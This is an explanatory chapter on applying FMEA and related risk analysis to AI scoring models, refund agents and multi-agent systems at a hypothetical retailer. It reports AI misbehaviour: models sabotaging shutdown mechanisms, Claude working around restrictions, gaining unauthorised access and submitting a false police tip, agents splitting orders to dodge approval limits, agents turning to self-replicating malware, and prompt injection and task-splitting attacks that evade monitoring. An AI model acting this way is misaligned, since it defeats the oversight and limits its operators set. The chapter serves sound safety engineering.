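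Reviewers may also become less careful with time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the first tenth of their reviews and the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the number of comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same period, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. The AI's code may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals, but the study had no direct measure of its quality.

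Constant requests for approval make user review less effective. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of AI agents mishandling people's files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 cases the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically rather than answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

Results from other tasks are better. *For the record*, a review of research on automated medical notes, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Doctors probably do well at this because they remember what they said and expect the software to mishear them. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool for people checking debt cases in which the defendant had not responded. The tool pointed them to the relevant passages in the documents. Their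 accuracy rose by 6% and they worked more than 25% faster.

### Turning review into a tested control

The retailer can test its reviewers by planting false claims among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers catch. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) warns that tests with planted errors can overstate how well reviewers detect natural ones, perhaps because planted errors are more obvious. The fraud reviewer should therefore base the planted claims on real frauds, including the empty laptop boxes.

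Reviewers' beliefs about a system's error rate can affect how carefully they check its work. *Counting the Bandages* tested this with AI reviewers checking drafts, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. Every reviewer looked something up when the instructions gave the true error rate, but when the instructions put it at 3%, 29 of 40 looked up nothing, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases. All the errors that escaped came from reviews that never looked at a line that would have exposed them. Human reviewers may behave differently, but a sales pitch claiming 99% accuracy could plausibly have the same effect on them.

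*Counting the Bandages* also cites an experiment on AI code review in which hiding misleading information restored detection, but warning about it did not. Similarly, the retailer could try having reviewers record a decision before they see the fraud score.

Reviewers also need enough time, knowledge and authority to disagree. If the retailer expects 40 decisions an hour from each reviewer, they have 90 seconds per case to read the messages, check the delivery record and decide whether to overrule the model. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having a second person inspect long runs of approvals.

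An AI can also check another AI's output, but this control needs testing too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested whether AI judges could distinguish complete clinical notes from copies with a fact missing. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, the best single judge scored between 0.53 and 0.65. Listing the facts from the consultation first, then checking the note for each, raised the score to 0.79. Even so, a rule that flagged any note without a critical fact raised few false alarms but caught only about a fifth of the notes with omissions.

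### Controls that fail together

Adding more AI checkers helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. If their errors had been independent, all nine should have been wrong together on fewer than one question. They were all wrong on 51. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth from the number of judges, *k*, and the average correlation between their errors, *φ*:

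k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

The whole panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. The models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer ones may make different mistakes. A similar pattern appeared in *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data for online shops, where 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Two judges from the same model family shared more errors than two from different families, so a new prompt for the same model adds little.

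The retailer's ordinary software can have the same weakness. The event tree for the home-collection failure gave the input check a 20% chance of missing a bad delivery file and monitoring a 30% chance. Leave aside the data engineer's holidays, and suppose the team discovers that both programs use one reference file, supplied by the delivery company, to look up what each status code means. In 10% of bad-feed events the reference file is wrong too, and neither program detects anything. In the other 90%, they miss independently at the original rates. The chance that both miss is now:

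0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.154

The joint miss rate rises from 0.06 to 0.154. With two bad feeds a year and appeals that miss half of the remaining faults, the yearly frequency of the worst outcome happens to equal the joint miss rate, so that outcome goes from about once in 17 years to about once in six and a half.

This changes which improvement is worth buying:

| Change | Worst outcomes a year | About once in |
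|---|---|---|
| Leave everything as it is | 0.154 | 6.5 years |
| Add a third program that uses the same file and otherwise misses 30% | 0.116 | 9 years |
| Halve both programs' own miss rates | 0.114 | 9 years |
| Stop monitoring from using the file | 0.084 | 12 years |
| Phone ten refused customers a week, which reveals half of the faults that the programs miss | 0.077 | 13 years |

The phone calls are a mediocre check, but they work better than two much better programs because they don't depend on the file. Even if both programs were otherwise perfect, the shared fault would cause the worst outcome about once in ten years. If the retailer makes both of the last two changes, the frequency falls to 0.042 a year, or once in 24 years.

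To find shared weaknesses, the team can check whether each pair of controls relies on the same data, person, supplier, server or assumption. Pan and colleagues advise against multiplying the reliabilities of separate parts without evidence that they fail independently. The retailer could gather such evidence by running the same 50 damaged files through both programs. About three files should get past both if the programs fail independently, compared with about eight if they have the shared fault. The test has to include cases where the reference file is wrong, or its results will be reassuring without showing whether both programs fail in those cases.

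### Accepting the risk that remains

Once the controls are working, someone has to decide whether the residual risk is acceptable. The people named in the retailer's existing rules for blocking a launch can also sign off on this risk: the system's owner up to level 3, the chief executive for level 4 and the board for level 5. For the home-collection failure, the record might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
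|---|---|
| Risk | Reviewers refuse valid home-collection claims for up to a year (level 4) |
| Estimate | Once in 24 years, with expert estimates from 8 to 60 |
| Evidence | Results from 50 damaged files, and 12 weeks of phone calls to customers |
| Conditions | Monitoring doesn't use the reference file, and the calls continue |
| People consulted | An organisation that represents disabled customers |
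| Signed by | The chief executive, with a copy to the board |
| Expires | After 12 months, or when a condition or any part of the system changes |

The military standard has a safeguard similar to the consultation. AcqNotes' *Element 7 accept risk and document* explains that a representative of the system's users must formally agree before anyone accepts a "Serious" or "High" risk. If the risk later turns out to be higher or lower than people thought, somebody has to accept the revised risk. For the retailer, the people at risk are mostly customers, who may never have heard of the scoring model.

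The expiry date prevents an old signature from covering a new system. When the year is up, the chief executive should ask for new test results, since a year without the failure is weak evidence that the controls work.

### Events that reopen the analysis

Some changes shouldn't wait for the expiry date:

| Event | Example | What the team repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | The data team retrains the scoring model | The tests with planted claims, and the worksheet rows that depend on scores |
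| New data | A second delivery company starts sending records | The list of parts, and the search for shared weaknesses |
| New permission | High scores start to trigger automatic refusals | The severity ratings, and every scenario the team ruled out |
| Near miss | A reviewer spots a wrong status code by chance | The occurrence and detection ratings for that failure |

A new permission can be the most serious of these because it may supply a step whose absence led the team to rule out a scenario. For example, if an engineer gave the scoring model a payment credential, the model could plausibly empty the refund account.

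A near miss can easily go unrecorded because nobody lost anything. But if the reviewer found the wrong code by luck, the controls failed, and the team has learned this without harming a customer.

### Warning signs and drills

Between reviews, the retailer needs a few indicators with thresholds that it has set in advance:

| Indicator | Normal | Investigate within a day | Act at once |
|---|---|---|---|
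| Home-collection parcels marked "not sent" | 6% | Above 10% | Above 20%: nobody refuses a claim because of the delivery record |
| Claims that score above the cut-off | 5% | Below 3% or above 8% | Below 1%: the payment software holds every claim over $200 |
| Refusals that customers overturn on appeal | 4% | Above 8% | Above 15%: a second person checks every refusal |

The second indicator has a lower threshold as well as an upper one because an unusually short queue can mean the model is missing fraud. All three indicators are percentages because raw counts can mislead. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with California's records of self-driving test cars leaving autonomous mode. Between December 2017 and November 2019, this happened 224 times with Waymo's cars and 58 times with Zoox's. But Waymo's cars had driven much further, so its rate was 0.083 per 1,000 miles, compared with 0.593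 for Zoox.

A lower alarm threshold gives earlier warnings but more false alarms. If an indicator is normally distributed and the alarm goes off at two standard deviations above the average, about 2.3% of ordinary days will trigger it. With 20 indicators checked daily, that makes about 168 false alarms a year, and staff will soon ignore them. At three standard deviations there would be about ten, but real faults would have to grow larger before they set off an alarm. The retailer might accept more false alarms for level 4 and 5 failures and fewer for the rest.

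An alarm is useful only if somebody acts on it. A drill tests this by starting a harmless version of the failure and timing the response. Suppose the head of risk puts renamed codes into a test copy of the system at nine o'clock on a Saturday night. The warning goes out in ten minutes, but the manager on duty reads it three hours later, doesn't know how to suspend refusals, and waits until Monday for the operations director. The company has failed the drill even though its software worked. Pan and colleagues suggest measuring how long it takes to detect and contain a fault, how many severe actions the controls miss, and what share of unsafe actions they stop before harm occurs.

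### Sorting the alarms with FMEA

A large system can produce more alarms than people can read. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) adapts FMEA to sort alarms into four severity levels. At the top level, automated processing stops. At the second, a person must review the result before anyone relies on it. Staff check a sample of third-level alarms from time to time, and software handles the fourth level.

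The method was tested on an early version of an AI agent that reads accounting documents for auditors. The agent processed 120 invented bundles of ten documents each. It processed 100 of these twice, once with a planted error, such as a wrong total, and once without, making 220 runs. The monitors raised 10,453 alarms, and the sorting rules passed on 243 of them (2.3%) for staff to read.

That figure is weak evidence about safety. Of the 243 alarms, 220 occurred because the simulator counted hidden computer files as missing documents. The alarms also looked the same in runs with and without the planted errors. The agent was treating every document as an invoice, and the step that should have compared documents received none. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether the method would alert the right person to a real accounting error.

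The monitors did detect the invoice fault, which accounted for 10,057 of the alarms. But each of those alarms was rated only at the third severity level, so the rules sent them all to automatic tracking, even though the fault helped make the agent useless at finding errors. Boston and colleagues conclude that companies should start monitoring early and fix faults like this first. The retailer could avoid the rating problem by grouping repeated alarms and rating their common cause. It should also plant some severe errors and count how many reach a person.

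### Reviewing incidents

Surgeons have long held morbidity and mortality conferences, where they discuss deaths and complications to learn from them, not to assign blame. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar meetings for errors and near misses involving AI in hospitals. The person who notices a problem records the AI system's input and output, what a safe output would have been, what staff did next and how they discovered the error. Investigators then save the logs and find out which version of the model was running. If the logs are missing, the review continues, and the gap may itself need fixing.

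The reviewers describe each event by its trigger, mechanism, effect on care and corrective action. One example concerns methotrexate, an arthritis drug that can kill a patient who takes a weekly dose every day. The trigger was an incomplete medical record and a pill bottle labelled "daily". The mechanism was that the model accepted the label, and the effect was a recommendation to keep prescribing the drug daily. The corrective actions included an automatic check on how often the patient takes it and a pharmacist's review of risky refills. Each action gets an owner, a deadline and a follow-up. Mui and colleagues want the people in charge of the review to be independent of the AI's developers and its vendor.

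The proposal has had very little testing. Two clinicians classified five cases and agreed on all 20 classifications, but they have the same initials as two of the paper's four authors. The cases also came from prompts written for AI models, not from the treatment of real patients. Nobody has yet shown that these reviews prevent repeat failures.

Experience with ordinary hospital investigations suggests that they are most likely to fall short in their corrective actions. *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation in Local Health Care Incident* found that fewer than 7% of recommendations were strong ones that changed the system. *Our first review*, a study of public hospitals in Hong Kong, describes an antibiotic dosing error that followed an unclear conversation between a nurse, a dispenser and a pharmacist. The investigators recommended telling other staff about the incident,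 but didn't establish why the conversation had been unclear.

The retailer could easily do the same. Suppose reviewers refuse 41 valid home-collection claims before one customer appeals with a photograph of the collection receipt. The natural response is to email reviewers and ask them to be more careful with delivery records, but a stronger one is to make the software look for a collection receipt before it lets anyone refuse the claim. Three months later, the head of risk can run the same renamed code through a test copy of the system and check whether valid claims are still refused.

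## Redoing the analysis for an agent that acts through tools

Suppose the retailer introduces version 3, the refund agent. The agent still receives the fraud score, so the worksheet rows for version 1 remain relevant. But most of their ratings are out of date, because they were based on a person or a simple program acting on the score.

### From one score to a series of actions

The scoring model produces one output per request, and that output is either right or wrong. The agent might take 50 steps to settle one claim, including reading the customer's messages, searching the order database, checking the policy, sending the money and updating the record. Each step depends on what earlier steps found, so one early mistake can make the rest of the work wrong even though every later step looks reasonable. The team therefore has to analyse whole runs, meaning everything the agent does to settle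 a claim.

*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents' failures into ten kinds under three headings. Reasoning failures include ignoring an instruction or overlooking something from earlier in the run. In an action failure, the agent picks a tool that contradicts its own reasoning, uses a tool wrongly or gets an error from one. Control-flow failures are stopping too early, repeating steps or carrying on after finishing. The scoring model can't stop halfway or repeat its work, so it has no control-flow failures. The refund agent could pay a customer and stop before updating the order, and another run might then pay the same customer again.

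In the 900 records that Roig read, some models guessed how a database was laid out instead of looking, and some drew wrong conclusions from irrelevant data. Those models date from 2025, and newer ones may do this less often, but it is still worth adding a question to the worksheet about what would happen if the agent used each tool before checking the facts.

Finding the faulty step afterwards can be difficult. When Bi and colleagues asked language models directly to diagnose failed runs, the best, GPT-5.1, was right about 18% of the time. Their own tool, which first turns the run into a structured diagram, did better, but on runs from hand-built agent systems it still found the faulty step only 22–34% of the time. This is partly because a capable agent sometimes corrects itself, so the first mistake may not be the one that caused the failure. The refund team may never learn why the agent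 made a particular bad payment, so it needs controls that work whatever the reason.

### Two worksheet rows, before and after

The team redoes the rows for the score format and for excessive trust in the score. The figures are invented, as before.

| Version | Failure mode | Cause | Effects | Existing controls | S | O | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scores arrive on a scale of 0 to 1, not 0 to 100 | A model update changes the format | The retailer pays $5,000 in false claims before a manager notices the empty review queue | Staff test ten sample requests before each update | 1 | 4 | 2 |
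| 3 | The agent pays the same refund again and again | An update changes the payment software's confirmation message for orders that include a gift card, and the agent reads it as an error | One $900 claim costs the retailer $3 million in 28 hours | Staff test ten sample requests before each update | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | Reviewers refuse claims because of the score alone | The queue is long and the score looks authoritative | Up to 120 honest customers a month lose a $40 refund, or $57,600 in a year | A manager rereads one refusal in five before it goes out | 2 | 5 | 4 |
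| 3 | The agent refuses claims because of the score alone | Its instructions tell it to be careful with high scores | 1,000 honest customers a month lose a $40 refund, or $480,000 in a year | A manager rereads one refusal in five the next morning | 3 | 5 | 5 |

The first two rows have the same kind of cause, an update that changes a message format. In version 1, the payment software paid each claim at most once, however wrong the score was, but the agent has a payment tool and, as far as it can tell, a good reason to try again. If it tries every 30 seconds, it pays out $108,000 an hour. If a laptop claim went wrong at 6 p.m. on Friday, the retailer would lose an amount equal to its $3 million reserve before 10 p.m. on Saturday.

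The detection rating gets worse although the test is the same. In version 1 the new format affected every score, so any of the ten sample requests would probably have revealed it. The agent's actions vary with the order. If one order in ten includes a gift card, the chance that ten random samples include none is:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

Severity now depends largely on what the agent has permission to do. If a developer also lets it report suspected fraudsters to the database that lenders use, each wrongful refusal could become a false accusation. At 1,000 a month, the agent would reach its hundredth in about three days, which would raise the last row from level 3 to level 4 without any change to the model. Conversely, a payment tool that can refund each order only once would remove the $3 million failure. The team should list the agent's permissions before it rates any failures.

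The loss from repeated payments is the hourly rate multiplied by the time it takes to notice the fault and stop it. In the retailer's earlier drill, the manager on duty read a warning three hours after it arrived. The same delay here would cost $324,000, even if the manager stopped the agent immediately after reading the warning. To keep the loss under $10,000, someone would have to stop the agent within about five and a half minutes, at any hour of the night.

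No company can expect that of its staff, so software has to block the payment. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a control of this kind in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It uses a classifier to detect a model trying to escape its test environment. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

The agent refuses claims just as quickly, but a manager can reverse a refusal the next morning and apologise. The two failures need different protection, and the detection rating doesn't show this. The retailer could record two durations in each row, one for how long the failure takes to do serious harm and one for how long the control takes to stop it.

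### How rare errors add up

Suppose the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of making a severe error at each step. With 50 steps in a run and 100,000 runs a month, the expected number of severe errors a month is:

0.000001 × 50 × 100,000 = 5

The scoring model, with one step per request and the same error rate, would make one error about every ten months. If the agent's errors are independent, it will make at least one in more than 99% of months.

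The board's limit for level 5 losses is one chance in 1,000 a year. The agent takes 60 million steps a year, so to meet the limit by accuracy alone, it could make a catastrophic error no more than about once in 60 billion steps. Testing can't establish that rate, because 95% confidence would require about 180 billion steps without such an error, which would take 3,000 years at the retailer's current volume.

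The figure of five assumes that every step can do severe harm. If 47 of the 50 steps only read information and three can change something, the expected number could be as low as 0.3 a month. The true number is probably in between, because an agent that misreads a record may then make a bad payment.

Severe errors that average five a month may also come in clusters, because runs that use the same model, instructions and tools tend to fail together. The retailer might have none for most of the year and then 60 on the day after an update. Staff could handle five bad refunds a month as routine work, but 60 in a day could overwhelm them. A limit on each refund wouldn't prevent this, so the retailer also needs a limit on the total.

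### Microsoft's forecast and the year that followed

Microsoft has run something close to a test of how well FMEA predicts agents' failures. Its AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, applied the method to existing agents and to ones it expected to see. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues, April 2025) reports the results. According to Microsoft, the team drew on its own attacks on the company's agents, advice from colleagues across the company, and interviews with outside developers.

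The list had 27 failure modes. Ten were new with agents, such as one agent impersonating another. The other 17, such as invented facts or incorrect permissions, already affected other AI systems but could do more damage in an agent.

In June 2026 Microsoft released a second version, based on a year of attacking deployed agents. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* shows that at least three predictions held up well. Human approval often failed as a safeguard, and the testers exploited this more consistently than any other weakness. They also often succeeded with prompt injection, in which outside content contains instructions that the agent follows, and with memory poisoning, which plants false or harmful information for the agent to use later. Bryan and colleagues had called prompt injection potentially the most significant failure mode for agents, and a year later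 it was still the testers' most reliable way in.

All three came from the 17 older failures. A team with little time could reasonably start with the failures it already knows and ask what each could lead to, given the agent's permissions.

The second version added seven categories:

- Someone tampers with a component that the agent gets from a third party.
- An attacker redirects the agent's goal without taking over the whole agent.
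- One agent believes another's false claims about its identity or authority.
- An image or a screen layout misleads an agent that operates a computer as a person would.
- Misleading information from early in a session affects later decisions.
- An attacker abuses the protocols that connect agents to tools.
- The agent reveals how it works, which helps an attacker plan.

Microsoft presents some of these as refinements. The first version already covered compromised agents, for example, but didn't treat a redirected goal as a separate problem. It covered nothing quite like the attacks on agents that operate a screen. Such agents moved from research into products during the year. The standard protocol for connecting models to tools also spread quickly, and related software had 99 published security flaws in 2025. A team using FMEA examines the parts on its diagram, so it will tend to miss failures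 in parts that nobody has added yet.

This is a weak test of foresight because the people who made the predictions also ran the tests and judged the results. Attackers may look hardest for the weaknesses they expect. Microsoft reports frequencies in words such as "very high" rather than numbers, and its announcement acknowledges that some predictions proved wrong over the year but doesn't name them. A year of simulated attacks reveals little about failures that need no attacker, such as staff forgetting how to do the agent's job. Still, the list grew by a quarter in 14 months, and the retailer should expect its own list for the agent to go out of date at least as fast.

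### Controls sized to the worst case

If human approval is unreliable, the retailer has to consider how much damage the agent could do when nobody stops it. UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity adapted NIST's framework for agents in its *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile* of February 2026. According to PPC Land (2026), the profile similarly recommends treating an agent as untrusted and placing strict limits around it when people can't see its reasoning clearly enough. The American security agencies CISA and NSA issued guidance on agents in April 2026, and Singapore also has a framework.

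The Berkeley profile defines six levels of autonomy, from L0, where a person directly controls the system, to L5, where the user only observes. Oversight should increase with autonomy. At L4 and L5, the organisation needs an emergency shutdown, full activity logs and permissions tied to defined roles.

The most useful control for the refund agent is least privilege, which means giving a system only the access its task requires. The payment software could let the agent send refunds only to the customer's original card, once per order, and for no more than the order's price. The agent then couldn't repeat the $900 refund even if it misread every confirmation.

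Spending and rate caps limit the damage from failures that the team hasn't thought of. The daily cap of $180,000 would stop the repeated laptop payments in under two hours. The retailer pays about $5,500 in refunds in an average hour, so it could also set an hourly cap of $15,000, which would stop the repeated payments in about eight minutes. The hourly cap would sometimes delay honest refunds at busy times, but the protection is worth the delay.

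The retailer can also increase the agent's autonomy in stages:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Most it can pay from Friday to Sunday | Severity if every payment is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recommend a decision for a clerk to carry out | $0 | Depends on the clerk |
| 2 | Pay refunds of up to $50, to a total of $5,000 a day | $15,000 | 2 |
| 3 | Pay refunds of up to $200, to a total of $50,000 a day | $150,000 | 3 |
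| 4 | Pay refunds of up to $200 itself and larger ones with approval, to a total of $180,000 a day | $540,000 | 3 |

Success at one stage is limited evidence for the next. If the average refund at stage 2 is $25, the agent can pay about 6,000 refunds a month. If none were bad in a month, the retailer could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 2,000 are bad. At 100,000 refunds a month, that rate would still allow up to 50 bad ones. The retailer should therefore raise each cap only to an amount it could afford to lose, and test the agent with planted false claims before moving to the next stage.

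Human approval works best when people have few decisions to make, so the retailer should save it for actions that are hard to undo. Microsoft recommends stricter approval for actions that are less reversible or could do wider damage. The agent could refuse claims by itself, because staff can reverse a refusal. A person would have to approve refunds above $200, because the retailer can rarely recover money paid to a fraudster. The agent would have no tool for reporting customers to the fraud database, because a lender might act on a false report before anyone corrected it.

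If 3% of refunds are over $200, staff have about 100 to approve each day. If they had to approve every refund, they would have more than 3,000 a day, and the evidence on human review suggests that they would only glance at most of them. Microsoft also advises showing the reviewer what the agent's tools are about to do, rather than the agent's own description of it.

Independent logs matter because the agent can alter order records. If it marks a laptop as returned when no parcel has arrived, a daily comparison of refunds with order records would show no discrepancy, because the agent wrote both. The comparison should use the warehouse scanners' log, which the agent can't edit. The Berkeley profile warns that detailed logs can amount to surveillance, as PPC Land reports, and recommends recording only what is necessary and setting a date to delete it.

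Finally, the retailer needs a way to stop the agent without relying on it. The person on duty could cancel the agent's payment credential and have the payment software hold any refunds already in the queue. Asking the agent to stop is not a reliable control. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* says the Berkeley profile cites tests in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism 79 times out of 100.

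That article praises the profile's account of the risks but criticises its controls. The first complaint is that the checkpoints come too late. The profile suggests that a person step in after, for example, a certain number of tool calls, but the agent may have made the decisions that matter by then. The second is that stopping one agent doesn't recall work it has already handed to others. The third is that fixed permissions don't suit an agent whose tasks keep changing. The Stanford Law School article recommends checking each action before it happens, and promotes its author's own list of 48 controls for doing so.

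The first complaint seems overstated. According to PPC Land, the profile also calls for checks on an agent's plans before it carries them out and human approval of anything it sends outside the organisation. The second is more serious and applies even to a single agent, because a payment already in the queue will go through unless the payment software holds it. The third matters less to the retailer than to a company with a general-purpose assistant, because refunds are a narrow task and fixed permissions suit them. An agent that needs a new permission should have to wait for a new analysis.

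### The false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended behaviour by Claude on real websites and servers. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its web tool. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the effects to be minimal.

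In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form. Claude claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description and left the name and contact fields blank, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police did not learn of it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after Claude submitted it.

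An FMEA of the web tool could have included a row for forms the model submits when it shouldn't, but the worksheet alone might not have led anyone to think of the police. STPA seems better suited because this could happen without any part breaking. The analyst would take the command "submit the form" and look for situations where it is dangerous. If the pages are random, one of them may belong to a police force, a hospital or a court. A premortem could have produced the same idea if somebody had asked which page would be the worst to land on.

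More than a year earlier, Bryan and colleagues had also listed effects outside an agent's intended environment among the possible results of failure. All of this is easier to see in hindsight, but a team that listed the agent's permissions first would at least have asked whether the test required the ability to submit forms on live sites.

On the retailer's scale, this failure would get the worst detection rating, a 5, because the form was sent before anyone at Anthropic reviewed it. Reading old transcripts helps a company learn from a failure and tell the people affected, but it doesn't improve the rating. Anthropic may have found the tip in fewer than 81 days, because that figure includes any time between finding it and notifying the police.

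The order of the search probably added to the delay. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the review began in July with cybersecurity tests. Anthropic looked for severe incidents first and broadened the search to milder ones only after it stopped finding severe ones. The retailer's ranking rule also makes lesser failures wait longer. The tip was minor partly because a spam filter caught it. If a detective had followed it up, the tip could have wasted time on a murder case or cast suspicion on an innocent person.

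A search of old records can also miss severe incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts that uncovered three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The scan had overlooked a set of transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth case among them, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages and found the same four cases and no others as serious.

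Finding the four known cases again is a useful check on the search, but four cases are too few to show that the search misses very little. A search that missed 30% of incidents would still find all four about 24% of the time.

The occurrence rating is harder to set. Rijo points out that Anthropic's October report doesn't give the number of incidents or the share of runs in which they happened, so outsiders can't calculate a rate from it. Anthropic has switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring is reliable. The new tools blocked every case in the report, but cases the company didn't already know about would be a harder test.

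Fortune reports that Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task because of a restriction, it works around the restriction instead of stopping. The refund agent will meet restrictions every day, including the retailer's own limits. If the $200 limit applies to each payment, a persistent agent might settle a $900 claim in five parts, so the limit should apply to the whole order. Before launch, the team can use a test copy of the system to give the agent claims it can't complete within its permissions, and count how often it stops and passes them to a person.

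## Analysing systems of several agents

Suppose the retailer divides the refund agent's work among four agents. One summarises the customer's messages, one checks the order and delivery records, one decides the claim and one sends the money. The refund team tests each agent alone, and all four pass.

A customer then writes, "I think my son posted the laptop back on Monday." The first agent shortens this to "customer returned laptop on Monday". The second finds no delivery record, reads the summary and lists the parcel as in transit. The third approves a refund because the retailer's policy allows early refunds for parcels in transit, and the fourth pays it. The laptop is still in the son's bedroom, and the retailer has lost $900, although each agent's work would look acceptable to someone who saw only that agent's part.

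Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Their report for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, covers agents that a single organisation sets up and controls.

People can also exploit the gap. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson describes a hacking group that used Claude to break a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to separate Claude agents. Anthropic's monitoring failed to catch the campaign because the harm came from combining the tasks.

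### Six ways a group can fail

Reid and colleagues describe six failure modes and illustrate each with an invented case, because companies had reported few real failures of agent systems by July 2025.

In a **cascading reliability failure**, one agent's mistake passes down a chain of agents that accept it without checking it. For example, a manufacturer's forecasting agent, which handles complex market data well, misreads 10,500 units on a bar chart as 105,000. The purchasing agent orders materials for 105,000, the planning agent books overtime, and the logistics agent reserves trucks and warehouses in three states. The company has committed millions before a manager notices.

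A **communication failure** can happen even when each message is correct. For example, after a power cut, the agent managing the grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning no longer about to fail. The agent that writes public announcements takes this to mean "repaired" and tells residents to use power normally. They switch on their appliances, which overloads the substation and causes a worse blackout.

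**Monoculture collapse** occurs when agents built on the same model share a blind spot. For example, a bank might use five agents that check for fraud in different ways but are all versions of one model. If that model misjudges a phrase that criminals have started to use, all five agents approve the fraudulent transactions, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. This is a common-cause failure, and the cause is the shared model.

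Agents can also talk one another into an error, which Reid and colleagues call **conformity bias**. For example, one agent on a panel planning a product launch argues early for social media advertising. The others agree, and the plan leaves out the trade shows that would have suited the product better. Having the agents answer before they see each other's answers should help, but it would not address a monoculture.

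An agent with a **deficient theory of mind** doesn't account for what other agents know or will do. For example, a shop's forecasting agent predicts a 300% jump in demand for old games consoles. The stock agent orders a huge number, assuming that prices will stay the same, but the pricing agent raises them by 250%, and demand collapses as the consoles arrive.

**Mixed motives** arise when agents' goals conflict. Suppose one agent tries to keep products in stock, and another tries to reduce the money tied up in them. When the second starts requiring the finance chief's approval for orders over $10,000, the first splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. Both agents meet their targets, but the company loses its bulk discounts. The retailer's persistent refund agent could split a $900 claim in the same way, but here two agents keep reacting to each other.

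Anderson describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave Claude agents conflicting instructions about which programming language to use for a shared project. The agents tried to shut one another down, and some resorted to self-replicating malware.

### Matching the arrangement to its failures

The Gradient Institute's method starts with how the agents are connected. These connections suggest which of the six failure modes to examine first, though all six deserve some attention in any group.

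| Arrangement | Example at the retailer | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| One agent does the whole task | Version 3, the refund agent | Its own unreliability, which any larger system will inherit |
| A central agent gives tasks to specialists | A claims manager assigns work to the four agents | Mistakes by the central agent, since the specialists don't see the whole task |
| A swarm discusses a shared problem with no leader | Several agents debate whether a run of claims is fraud | Conformity and false agreement |
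| Agents with permanent jobs deal with one another as needed | Separate agents handle refunds, stock and cash | Mixed motives, and wrong assumptions about other agents |

The team then designs a test for each likely failure. To study a cascade, it can plant the misread bar chart in a test copy of the system, add up the resulting losses, and time how long a manager takes to trace the cause. For monoculture, it can show all five fraud agents the same new scams and count how often they miss the same ones. It can test theory of mind by having each agent predict the others' next actions and checking whether the predictions were right.

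Reid and colleagues recommend four stages of testing, which gradually increase the harm a failure could do. They judge the evidence by its validity, meaning whether a test measures what it should and supports the conclusion people draw from it. They don't score each stage. They claim that confidence grows as results from different stages agree, and that a disagreement needs investigating before the next stage begins.

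| Stage | What its results can support | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation: the real agents act in a simplified virtual setting | Early clues about how the agents affect one another over time | Short runs, tidy inputs and missing tools can hide failures |
| Sandbox: the setting is realistic but isolated | Whether those clues hold under realistic constraints | A realistic setting may still differ from this company's |
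| Pilot: the agents do a little real work under close supervision | The first evidence from real conditions | The extra supervision may prevent failures that would appear later |
| Full deployment, with monitoring | How often known failures occur, and some evidence of new ones | People can already be harmed |

Because simulations are imperfect, Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor. If the four refund agents pay 4 of 1,000 simulated false claims, a factor of 5 gives an estimate of 2% in real use. They advise a smaller factor for a well-tested simulation of a simple, constrained setting and a larger one for a complex real-world system. If the agents pay none of the 1,000, multiplying the observed rate would still give zero, so the retailer should start from the highest rate that fits this result. That is about 0.3% at 95% confidence, and the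 same factor of 5 gives an estimate of up to 1.5%. Reid and colleagues also advise deliberately causing faults, because rare failures may never appear in ordinary runs.

The report presents no trial of the whole method. It also leaves out severity, which depends on what the agents are used for, so the retailer would still need its own severity scale.

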